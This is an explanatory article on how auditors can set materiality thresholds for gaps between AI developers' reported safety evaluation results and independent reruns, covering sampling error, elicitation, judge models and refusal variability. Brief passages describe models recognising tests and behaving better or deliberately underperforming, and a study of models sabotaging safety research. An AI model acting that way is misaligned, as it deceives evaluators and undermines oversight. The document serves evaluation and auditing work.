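# Setting materiality thresholds for discrepancies in reported AI safety evaluation results

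## Reported safety results, independent reruns and the meaning of "material"

When a developer publishes a number for how safely its model behaves, an outside evaluator may repeat the test and get a different one. A materiality threshold is the size of true difference, fixed before the repeat, above which the discrepancy counts as material, meaning likely to change the judgement of a reasonable person who relies on the report. Financial auditors have used materiality for decades, but the idea is new in AI, and there is no settled way to set the threshold.

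The *reported result* is the safety metric that the developer publishes, with whatever it discloses about the method. An *independent rerun* is a repeat of that evaluation by someone outside the company. The *gap* is the difference between the two results, signed so that a positive gap means the model is less safe than reported.

### What developers report

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a long document that reports how the model did in testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages and hundreds of figures.

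Some of those figures are failure rates, the share of test cases in which the model does the unsafe thing. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted the replies that did not facilitate the harm. Through the programming interface, with no other instructions, 94.67% of replies were harmless, a failure rate of 5.33%. On claude.ai, the consumer app, where a standing set of instructions (the system prompt) steers the model, the failure rate was 0.47%, about an eleventh as high. The rate also depends on how replies are graded. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and many of the replies it flagged discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail.

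The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says dangerous-capability tests aim to find out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam that includes images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

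Companies also set their own score thresholds. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, in which the model has to plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. If a rerun scored 0.02 lower on both, only the first score would fall below the threshold. On the virology exam, the score would have to fall by more than 0.35 to reach the experts' average.

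Some thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra places the model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. No single test score determines whether a model meets that definition, so a discrepancy in one score can only strengthen or weaken the evidence for a human judgement.

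### Who reruns the tests, and why

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its system card in-house, as developers generally do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, object to companies "grading their own homework" and want independent auditors with access to non-public information to check safety claims. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

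Only some outside testing produces a gap in the sense used here. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes *confirmatory assessments*, in which an outsider examines how the developer did its own tests and whether the conclusions follow. These can include a review of the method, a review of the whole argument for safety, or replication testing, which is an independent rerun of the developer's evaluation. A robustness assessment instead applies the outsider's own methods. Gray Swan, a security company, did this when it used an automated attacker to try 200 harmful or dual-use queries on Fable 5.1 and extracted useful information on two. That 1% is useful to know, but subtracting it from Anthropic's 5.33% would not give a meaningful gap, because the questions, the attacker and the safeguards were all different.

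Full reruns take a lot of time and computing power, so assessors more commonly rerun only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. The 0.81 above would be an obvious candidate. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often reveals mistakes in the original implementation, surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording, or bias in the scoring. It also warns that models are not deterministic, so some variation will remain however carefully people work.

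### A running example

A developer reports that its model complied with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 2.0%. An auditor tests the model on another 1,000 requests of the same kind and finds that it complied with 35, or 3.5%. The auditor's rate is 1.5 percentage points (pp) higher. The rest of the discussion uses these invented numbers.

How much of the 1.5 pp could be luck? Imagine the developer repeating its test many times, each time with 1,000 fresh requests of the same kind. The count of failures would move about, perhaps 17 one time and 24 the next. The standard error is the typical size of that movement. For a failure rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent requests it is

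$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This comes to 0.44 pp for the developer's result and 0.58 pp for the auditor's. The squares of independent errors add, so the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.44^2 + 0.58^2}$, or about 0.73 pp. It shrinks slowly with more data, and to halve it, the developer and the auditor would need 4,000 requests each.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. For the gap, the interval is 1.5 ± 1.43 pp, or roughly 0.07 to 2.93 pp. This corresponds to the auditor's procedure finding between 7 and 293 more failures per 10,000 requests than the developer's.

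The gap between the two results is a better test of agreement than whether their intervals overlap. The developer's interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9% and the auditor's from 2.4% to 4.6%, an overlap that people often mistake for agreement. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two standard errors together (0.44 + 0.58 = 1.02), but the standard error of the gap is only 0.73.

This arithmetic accounts only for chance. It assumes that the requests are independent, which is false if half of them are rewordings of the same few prompts, and that both sides used the same settings and graded replies the same way.

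### Three separate questions

When an independent rerun doesn't match a reported safety result, people tend to conflate three questions: whether the gap is real, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether somebody did something wrong. An auditor can answer any one of these without answering the others.

A gap is real if it would remain after both sides had tested an unlimited number of requests under matching conditions. Chance or a difference in counting can produce an apparent gap. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how counting affected the scores of Claude Fable 5, which hands some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI published two different sets of scores for Fable 5, neither of them wrong. One included the older model's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

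A real gap is material if it is large enough to matter, and collecting more data won't settle whether it is. With a million requests on each side, a true gap of 0.1 pp would be easy to distinguish from chance but might still not matter to anyone.

Fault depends on how the discrepancy arose. Brundage and colleagues distinguish error, which is unintentional, from fraud, which is deliberate, and they expect lighter kinds of audit to catch error more readily than fraud. The auditor may also be at fault. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own checks of safety benchmarks and found five kinds of failure in which hidden implementation details could by themselves produce the conclusion. None of their results passed all the checks they thought a confirmed finding should pass. They studied two models and five benchmarks, so the work shows that such failures can happen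 but gives little evidence of how often. Still, it is reason enough not to assume that the rerun is correct when it differs from the reported result.

### What makes a gap material

The US legal meaning of "material" comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. A shareholder had sued over what a proxy statement left out. The lower court had asked whether a reasonable shareholder *might* consider the omitted facts important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, since companies would respond by overwhelming shareholders with trivial information. It ruled that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available".

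Auditors adopted this test. *AS 2105* (2010), a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, quotes the test and treats a misstatement as material if it is large enough to influence a reasonable investor's judgement. For AI safety results, "a reasonable person who relies on the report" can replace the investor.

Whether an error alters the "total mix" depends on how the reader uses Claude. An error of 1.5 percentage points in the 5.33% failure rate would probably not alter the mix for someone who uses Claude only through claude.ai, because that person can also see the app's figure of 0.47%. For a business that builds on the API without a system prompt, 5.33% is the relevant figure.

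Fault can also affect whether a discrepancy is material. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider qualitative factors as well as amounts, and notes that sensitive circumstances such as a conflict of interest can make a smaller misstatement matter. If a developer quietly dropped five failures to cut its count from 25 to 20, the effect is only 0.5 percentage points, but a reader who learned of it would have grounds to doubt every other number in the document. It seems right to measure the size of a gap separately from the blame for it, while accepting that proof of manipulation may be material however small the gap.

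### Material to whom?

Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to verify safety claims. These groups make different decisions, and the same 1.5 pp discrepancy affects those decisions differently.

For a regulator enforcing a legal ceiling, whether a discrepancy is material depends on how far the results are from that ceiling. If the ceiling were 3%, the developer's 2.0% would pass and the auditor's 3.5% would not. If the ceiling were 10%, the regulator could tolerate a much larger gap.

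A deployer, meaning a business that builds the model into its own product, has to deal with the failures. If its users send 10,000 harmful requests a month, it would expect 200 harmful replies based on the developer's figure and 350 based on the auditor's. A deployer whose staff can follow up 250 cases a month could handle the first number but not the second, while one whose staff can follow up 400 could handle either.

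An investor is likely to care less about a single failure rate than about what it implies for lawsuits, lost customers and management's honesty, so several small discrepancies that all favor the company could matter more than one large one. An insurer might look at the ratio of the rerun failure rate to the reported one. If claims rise in proportion to failures, a failure rate of 3.5% rather than 2.0% means 75% more claims.

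Members of the public mostly want to know which model is safer, and even small errors can change the answer. Anthropic's table of harmless replies through the API lists five models, four of which score between 96.34% and 97.09%, a spread of 0.75 percentage points. Lowering the best model's score by 1.5 points would move it to fourth place.

An auditor writing one report for all these readers therefore has to either say whose judgement the threshold protects or use the strictest threshold any of them needs.

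### No agreed number

The PCAOB requires financial auditors to express materiality as a specified amount when planning an audit, and TXCPA's *Beyond the 5% Rule* (2026) gives 5% of net income as an example of a starting point. Proposals for auditing AI do not yet include an equivalent requirement or starting point.

*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest, proposing four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit supports. At AAL-1, an auditor spends weeks or a few months on one system, runs tests from outside and takes most of the company's statements on trust. An AAL-2 audit takes at least months, and the auditor can read internal documents, interview staff and remove safeguards for testing. AAL-3 requires years of continuous access to everything the company does, and AAL-4 is meant to hold up even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues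 recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, at a very rough cost of a million dollars or more per audit. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

Reruns begin at AAL-2, where auditors "reproduce a sample of internal evaluations to verify they were conducted as described". The description of the level does not specify how close the new result must be to the reported one. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether 3.5% reproduces 2.0%, and both would be following the proposal. The glossary has no entry for "material", although auditors at AAL-3 are supposed to detect "material misrepresentations". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI, unlike finance, has no consensus on how large a change in a system should trigger a new certification, and no universally accepted set of audit criteria that is detailed enough. In *The Launch of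 AVERI*, a post announcing a non-profit that works on AI auditing, Brundage adds that the paper offers only a vision and that actual standards need much more detail. He calls AEF-1, an early standard for outside evaluators that some of the non-profit's staff helped write, a "bronze standard".

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations of language models fail, found no universal threshold or mandatory safety floor in the evidence it covers. Individual projects do set their own limits. For example, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a tender evaluation system with an acceptance threshold of 5%, fixed in advance, and an observed rate of inconsistent decisions of 2.8%. This threshold is unrelated to the accountants' 5%, and it limits a system's error rate, not the difference between two measurements of that rate. No 2026 auditing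 standard found so far sets a numerical threshold for that difference.

For now, developers decide for themselves whether a discrepancy is material, after seeing the results. When Anthropic recently updated its implementation of the virology exam, the scores of two earlier models changed. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic judged that these shifts were not meaningful differences in dangerous capability. That may well be correct, but Anthropic gave no figure for how large a shift would have to be to count as meaningful.

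## Checking that the two results measure the same thing

In the running example, the auditor measured a failure rate 1.5 pp higher than the developer did. Before asking whether the difference is due to chance or whether it matters, the auditor has to check that both sides measured the same thing. Accountants do something similar when a company's books disagree with its bank statement. They list the items that could account for the difference, such as payments that haven't cleared yet, and see how much of it remains unexplained. For a safety test, the list covers the model version, the system prompt and safeguards, the test items, the elicitation (the prompting, tools and computing power that testers use to bring out what a model can do), the number of attempts, the scoring, and whether the model seems to notice that it is being tested.

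### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known discrepancy of this kind involved several of these items at once, though it concerns mathematics rather than safety. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI produced with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a new model, o3. According to Business Ghana, chief research officer Mark Chen said on a livestream that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power per answer, while every other available model scored under 2%. The Decoder reported the exact figure as 25.2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI ran its own test and got about 10%.

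The gap is roughly four standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. Epoch AI suggests three other explanations in the method notes to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps), let the model compute for longer, or used an earlier set of 180 problems, where Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only guess.

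If the larger set contains the smaller, the change of problems can't alone explain the discrepancy. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. A model that gets those 45 right would score at least 15.5% on the 290 problems, even if it failed every problem that Epoch AI added.

The model had changed too, and the clearest evidence is in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC Prize, a non-profit, had tested a preview of o3 on its own set of puzzles in December. The preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with more, while the released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that it did not offer the preview's level of computing power. OpenAI also said that it had trained the preview on 75% of the puzzle dataset, so even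 these scores aren't strictly comparable.

The December figure probably wasn't wrong. OpenAI had also published a lower score at the time, which matched Epoch AI's, and Chen mentioned the aggressive settings. But many people took 25% to be the score of the product they would be able to use. If FrontierMath had been a test of dangerous capability, the gap would have been about −15 pp, and the released model would have been safer than reported.

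One explanation still possible is that OpenAI trained on the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that was still in preparation. Access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but an outsider would need the training records to rule it out.

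### The model, its safeguards and the test items

The auditor needs the dated identifier of the exact model version and its reasoning setting, because a product name like "o3" is not enough to identify a model. Confusion between versions is especially likely with tests run before release. The US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and warned that an updated version might give different findings.

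Safeguards can improve a model's result on one test and worsen it on another. They lower the failure rate on a test of compliance with harmful requests. Claude's failure rate on such a test was about eleven times as high without the consumer app's system prompt. Safeguards also lower the score on a test of dangerous capability, because a refusal counts as failing the task. Anthropic therefore tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, without its harmlessness safeguards where such a version was available. An auditor with only public access might get a lower score because the public model has its safeguards on.

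*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) showed that models with similar knowledge scores can differ widely in compliance. On chemistry questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with less than 15%. To determine whether a reported result measures knowledge or compliance, the auditor needs the full system prompt and a list of the filters and safety training in place during the test.

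The test items can also change, even under the same name. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a grader fault affecting one problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier and a wording error in another, and adjusted several models' scores. That tier has 48 private problems, so each is worth 2.1 pp, more than the gap in the running example. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the benchmark with a corrected version. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. Both o3 figures predate the corrected version.

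Items that never ran can also distort a score. Epoch AI had trouble connecting to a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and marked 21 of 290 problems as wrong after at least ten retries on each. The model's published accuracy was 10%, but it would have been about 17% if the model had solved all 21. A version number for the test set and a list of failed runs would let an auditor check for both kinds of problem.

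### Elicitation and the number of attempts

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from 2024, gave a model the source code of a program and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

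Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran the tests. They first used Meta's own prompt and then a system of their own, Naptime, which gave the model room to reason, a code browser, Python, a debugger and an automatic check on its answers. These are the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow tests, where 1.00 is a full pass on everything:

| Setup | Best of 1 try | Best of 10 tries | Best of 20 tries |
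|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Meta had reported 0.05, and the rerun got roughly the same number with one try and Meta's prompt. But the rerun didn't support the inference that the model was nearly incapable of the task. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they could make a difference to real security research, so Meta may have been right about the risk, although its test was weak evidence for that view.

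The auditor can't always assign a fixed share of the gap to each cause, because the effect of one change can depend on another. Naptime adds 0.69 to the score with one try and 0.80 with twenty. Going from one try to twenty adds 0.18 with Meta's prompt and 0.29 with Naptime. The sensible procedure is to start from the developer's settings, change one at a time in a stated order, and report the result at every step.

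Small changes to the test setup can affect a score as much as new tools. When Glazunov and Brand added a one-sentence instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability, the 20-try score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The auditor therefore needs the exact prompts, the tool code, and any limits on steps or computing power.

The number of attempts deserves its own line in the reconciliation. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

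$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the developer in the running example took one reply per request, while the auditor took two and counted a failure if either was harmful. With a true failure rate of 2.0% per reply, the auditor could find up to 3.96%. The same few requests tend to fail each time, so the increase would be smaller, but the auditor could still get 3.5% even if the failure rate per reply was the same in both tests.

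Evaluations reported in the same document can count attempts differently. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic averaged results on a software engineering test over 20 attempts, and the model passed an average of 9.65 of 42 tasks. For most of its own cybersecurity challenges, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 30 attempts. Both rules are valid, but a rerun that mixes them up will produce a large gap even if the model performs the same.

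A less clear case involves RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. A score of 0 matches the reference solution given to the model, and 1 matches a human expert. Anthropic ran a modified version of four tasks and reported a score of 0.2386 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to an outside analyst's comparison, the previous model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21 on the same four tasks when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. If that is right, the two testers' scores for the same model differed by 0.30, about ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

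Weak elicitation at Anthropic probably explains part of the 0.30 discrepancy, but Anthropic also warned that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. Without a fuller record of both setups, nobody outside can say how much each difference contributed. The evidence from Meta's tests is much stronger because Glazunov and Brand ran both setups themselves.

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A genuine success on a capability test shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean either that it can't or that the tester didn't draw the ability out. People who want to misuse the model can reword the prompt, add tools and keep trying, so a developer's score is closer to a minimum for what those people could achieve than to an estimate of it.

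Incentives may make this worse. A high score on FrontierMath helps sell a model, and OpenAI's headline figure came from aggressive settings. A high score on a bioweapons test can lead to stricter safeguards or a delayed release. This doesn't prove that any developer holds back on purpose, but it gives auditors reason to examine elicitation more closely when a low score benefits the developer.

### Scoring

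Two testers can have identical outputs and still publish different results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, took one model's answers to a set of school maths problems and changed only the answer-extraction filter, the code that picks the final answer out of the model's text. Accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566. Random variation didn't cause the difference, because the model's answers were the same. This was one model on one task, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is. Many reports would not mention the filter, so a reader comparing two results might not know that it differed.

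In a safety test, the equivalent is usually the judge model, a second AI model that reads each reply and decides whether it is harmful. The auditor can isolate the judge's effect by running its own judge on the developer's replies. Suppose the auditor's judge finds 33 failures where the developer's found 20. Scoring would then account for 1.3 pp of the 1.5 pp difference, and the models' behaviour for very little of it.

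This check requires the replies and the judge's exact version and prompt. US AISI (2024) printed its judge's prompt in an appendix to its report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described how it had developed the judge. The replies are harder to get. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none came with item-by-item outputs for the relevant tasks.

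Matching totals can be misleading too. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed and original models had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of them, the two models got different items right. An auditor whose rerun also gives 2.0% should check whether the same requests failed.

### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If the developer's requests look like test questions and the auditor's look like messages from customers, the auditor could find more failures in the same model. A model that recognises a capability test might instead do worse on purpose.

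Of the items on the list, whether the model recognised that it was being tested is the hardest to settle from records. If both sides kept the model's written reasoning, an auditor can compare how often it mentions being in a test in each run. But Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell an evaluation from real use without writing anything about it. Running the same requests in both a bare and a realistic setting helps, though a model that recognises both as tests will behave the same way in each.

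Recent outside work examines this problem but rarely produces two results that can be compared. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* summarises a 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gave four Claude models safety research tasks with opportunities to undermine the work quietly, and checked whether they could recognise text they had not written. It used Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, but did not repeat one of Anthropic's tests, so there is no reported result to compare with its findings. Published reruns of a 2026 system card's safety tests that show both numbers seem to be very rare or non-existent, so the best examples are still from 2024 and 2025.

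### What reports leave out

Much of the information needed to reconcile two results is never published. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard sheet of context to accompany every evaluation. It would cover who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It would also state the method's justifications, assumptions and limitations.

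They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on these elements, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30), what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15). Access and resources, which includes whether safeguards were on and how much time and computing power the testers had, averaged only 0.35. The scores measure disclosure, so an open report of a badly run test could score well.

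Standards bodies are only starting to work on this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments on draft guidance in early 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Some details will have to stay confidential. Anthropic withheld some of its bioweapons thresholds and results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the public but gave its complete assessment to outside testing partners. An auditor may therefore need a confidentiality agreement before reconciling the results.

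### Sorting the causes

Once the auditor knows which settings differed, it can use three questions to sort each part of the difference between the results by cause. It should check its own work for mistakes first.

1. Did the two sides test the same version of the model? If not, this part is a *change in the model*. The report may have been accurate when it came out and still not describe what people now use.
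2. Does the reported number follow from the developer's own outputs, using the method that the developer describes? If not, there is an *error in the report*.
3. Did the developer disclose the setting that differed? If so, this is a *disclosed difference of method*. If not, it is an *undisclosed choice of method*.

One discrepancy can have several causes. The o3 discrepancy came largely from a change in the model, but also from a difference in computing power that OpenAI disclosed only in passing. Meta's low scores came from a method it had disclosed, so Glazunov and Brand could read the prompt and use it. The RE-Bench discrepancy is harder to classify because Anthropic disclosed that its setup differed from METR's but gave few details. Errors are the simplest cause to deal with, and developers sometimes publish corrections, as Anthropic did in a changelog to its system card for Claude Opus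 4.5.

After matching the settings, the auditor tests the remaining gap against the threshold. The parts of the original gap with known causes still matter, and the most awkward is any part caused by an undisclosed choice.

### Can an undisclosed choice be material if the number is reproducible?

Suppose the developer in the running example counted a reply as harmful only if it contained complete instructions, but didn't mention this rule. The auditor gets exactly 2.0% using the same rule and 3.5% when it also counts partial instructions. The developer could fairly object that its number is correct and reproducible.

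That defence works against a charge of error but not one of omission, which was the issue before the Supreme Court in *TSC Industries*. If a regulator's 3% ceiling counts partial instructions, the regulator needs the missing sentence about scoring to tell whether the model passes, so the omission is material to the regulator.

The main objection is that every evaluation involves hundreds of choices. A determined auditor could always find one that changes the result, and a developer that disclosed them all would bury its readers in detail, which is what the Court wanted to avoid. A reasonable limit is to compare the reported result with the result under the setting that readers would have assumed. If the difference exceeds the materiality threshold, the omission is material. The auditor should write down the assumed setting before the rerun, so that it can't choose an unflattering one afterwards.

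Sometimes readers share no assumption about how a test was run. Few would have a firm expectation about the number of tries in a cybersecurity test, for instance. The best default is probably the number an attacker could realistically make, but auditors will disagree about what that number is.

Disclosure doesn't solve everything either. Meta's prompt was publicly available, and the conclusion still went well beyond what the test could support. An auditor who only repeated the test as Meta described it would have got 0.02 against a reported 0.05, and might well have approved the result.

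## Measuring how much a result varies between runs

Even with every setting matched, two runs of the same test on the same model seldom give the same number. To interpret the remaining gap, an auditor needs to know how far apart two honestly reported runs would be by chance. In the running example, the standard error of the gap was 0.73 pp, which assumes that each side drew fresh requests. If the auditor reruns the developer's requests instead, the gap due to chance is usually smaller. If the two sides use different judges, or the test involves AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), the formula leaves out some of the variation.

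### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. Above 0, the same request can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

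Temperature 0 doesn't make a model repeatable either, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by the AI company Thinking Machines. The company's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is that the load on a server varies, and so does the number of requests it processes together in a batch. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Occasionally this changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of replies were identical from one run to the next, although the model always picked the most likely token. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed much less often, in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

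The judge model also adds variation. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two judges label the same 35,005 replies from two small models. Llama 3.1 70B classified 5.6% of them as full compliance with a harmful request, and Claude 3.5 Haiku classified 8.3% that way. The 2.7 pp difference comes from the judges alone and is larger than the gap in the running example. A judge can also label identical replies differently. One of the small models gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts.

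*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares the judge with other sources of variation. Three judge models repeatedly labelled 141 replies from models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, using five wordings of the judging prompt and three temperatures. Disagreement between judges over particular replies made up 44% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), while the prompt wording and the judge's temperature each contributed less than 5%. The usual 95% confidence interval, which ignores these sources of variation, contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Other auditors can't reuse the 44% figure as a constant, because it rises to 87% if the analysis uses log-odds instead of probabilities.

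A longer test reduces judge variation when judges disagree about individual replies in no particular direction, because the disagreements average out. But if one judge is consistently harsher on a particular model's style of answer, that model's score is off by the same amount however many items the test has. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls adding items to fix this "futile" and recommends adding judges. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them doesn't show that they are right.

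The remaining source of variation is the choice of test items, which the standard error in the running example already accounts for. A rerun on the same items removes only that variation. If the auditor also uses the developer's judge, any constant bias in the judge cancels out in the gap between the two results but remains in each of them.

### How often refusals change

Larsen's study, first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measures how often a model switches between refusing and complying with the same harmful request. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every prompt under 20 sampling settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that initialize random sampling). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal,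 partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label across these settings.

Those percentages count a prompt as changed if even one reply in 20 gets a different label, so they are not the chance that a rerun disagrees with the original. If a model complied with a prompt 5% of the time and otherwise refused, 20 tries would have a 64% chance of producing both labels. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

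Over five seeds, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, depending on the model, compared with 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. The share also varied with the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, 27% of prompts changed label over the 20 settings when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge, and 32% when Llama 3.1 70B was.

Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt, based on how often the majority label from a smaller sample matches the majority label from all 20 replies. Majority voting is a sensible way to label a prompt but a poor way to estimate a failure rate, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer 30% of the time would usually count as safe. An auditor estimating the failure rate should instead use the share of replies that are harmful.

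All four models are far smaller than the frontier models that developers write system cards about, and Larsen warns that larger or closed models may behave differently. In the Llama model, the unstable prompts were concentrated among requests for copyrighted material, where it is less obvious what the model should do, and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable. A frontier developer that trains its model more thoroughly on borderline requests might therefore get steadier behaviour. But a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee steadier behaviour, since Qwen 3 8B refused more often than the other three models and also had the largest share of prompts that changed label. An auditor of a frontier model therefore has to measure the variation on that model.

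### Why the total can be steadier than the prompts

Suppose a model always fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, fails half the time on another 10, and never fails on the rest. Its failure rate is 2.5%. If an auditor repeats the test on the same prompts, only the 10 prompts that fail half the time can change the total. Each adds ½ × ½ = 0.25 to the variance of the number of failures, so the variance is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.6 failures, or 0.16 percentage points. With 1,000 fresh prompts of the same kind, the number of prompts that always fail would also vary. The standard deviation would then follow the usual formula, $\sqrt{0.025 \times 0.975 / 1000}$, which gives about 0.49 percentage points.

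| | Same prompts | Fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one run | 0.16 pp | 0.49 pp |
| Standard error of the gap between two runs | 0.22 pp | 0.70 pp |
| Size of a 1 pp gap, in standard errors | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation of the average of five runs | 0.07 pp | 0.47 pp |

With fresh prompts, chance would produce a gap of 1 pp or more about 15% of the time. With the same prompts, a 1 pp gap would require all ten wavering prompts to fail in one run and none in the other, which would happen about once in 500,000 pairs of runs. An auditor who used the fresh-prompt formula for a rerun on the same prompts could dismiss a real difference as noise. As *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out, results on the same items are not independent, so their variances don't simply add. Paired tests, described later, use this dependence.

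The last row of the table shows what repeats can achieve. If each side runs $n$ items $K$ times, the standard error of its result is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/K}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance in the probability of failure between prompts, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance when the model answers the same prompt again. In the example they are 0.0219 and 0.0025, so about 90% of the variance comes from the choice of prompts, and repeating the test barely reduces that part. When the results being compared use the same prompts, $\sigma_B^2$ drops out of the comparison, and five runs cut the standard deviation by more than half.

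*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to choose $K$. Evaluators run 100 items ten times each, estimate both variances, and use enough repeats to make $\sigma_W^2/K$ much smaller than $\sigma_B^2$. By that rule, one run would be nearly enough in the example. The rule suits an evaluator who wants to estimate performance on prompts in general, but an auditor checking a developer's number on the developer's own prompts benefits more from repeats.

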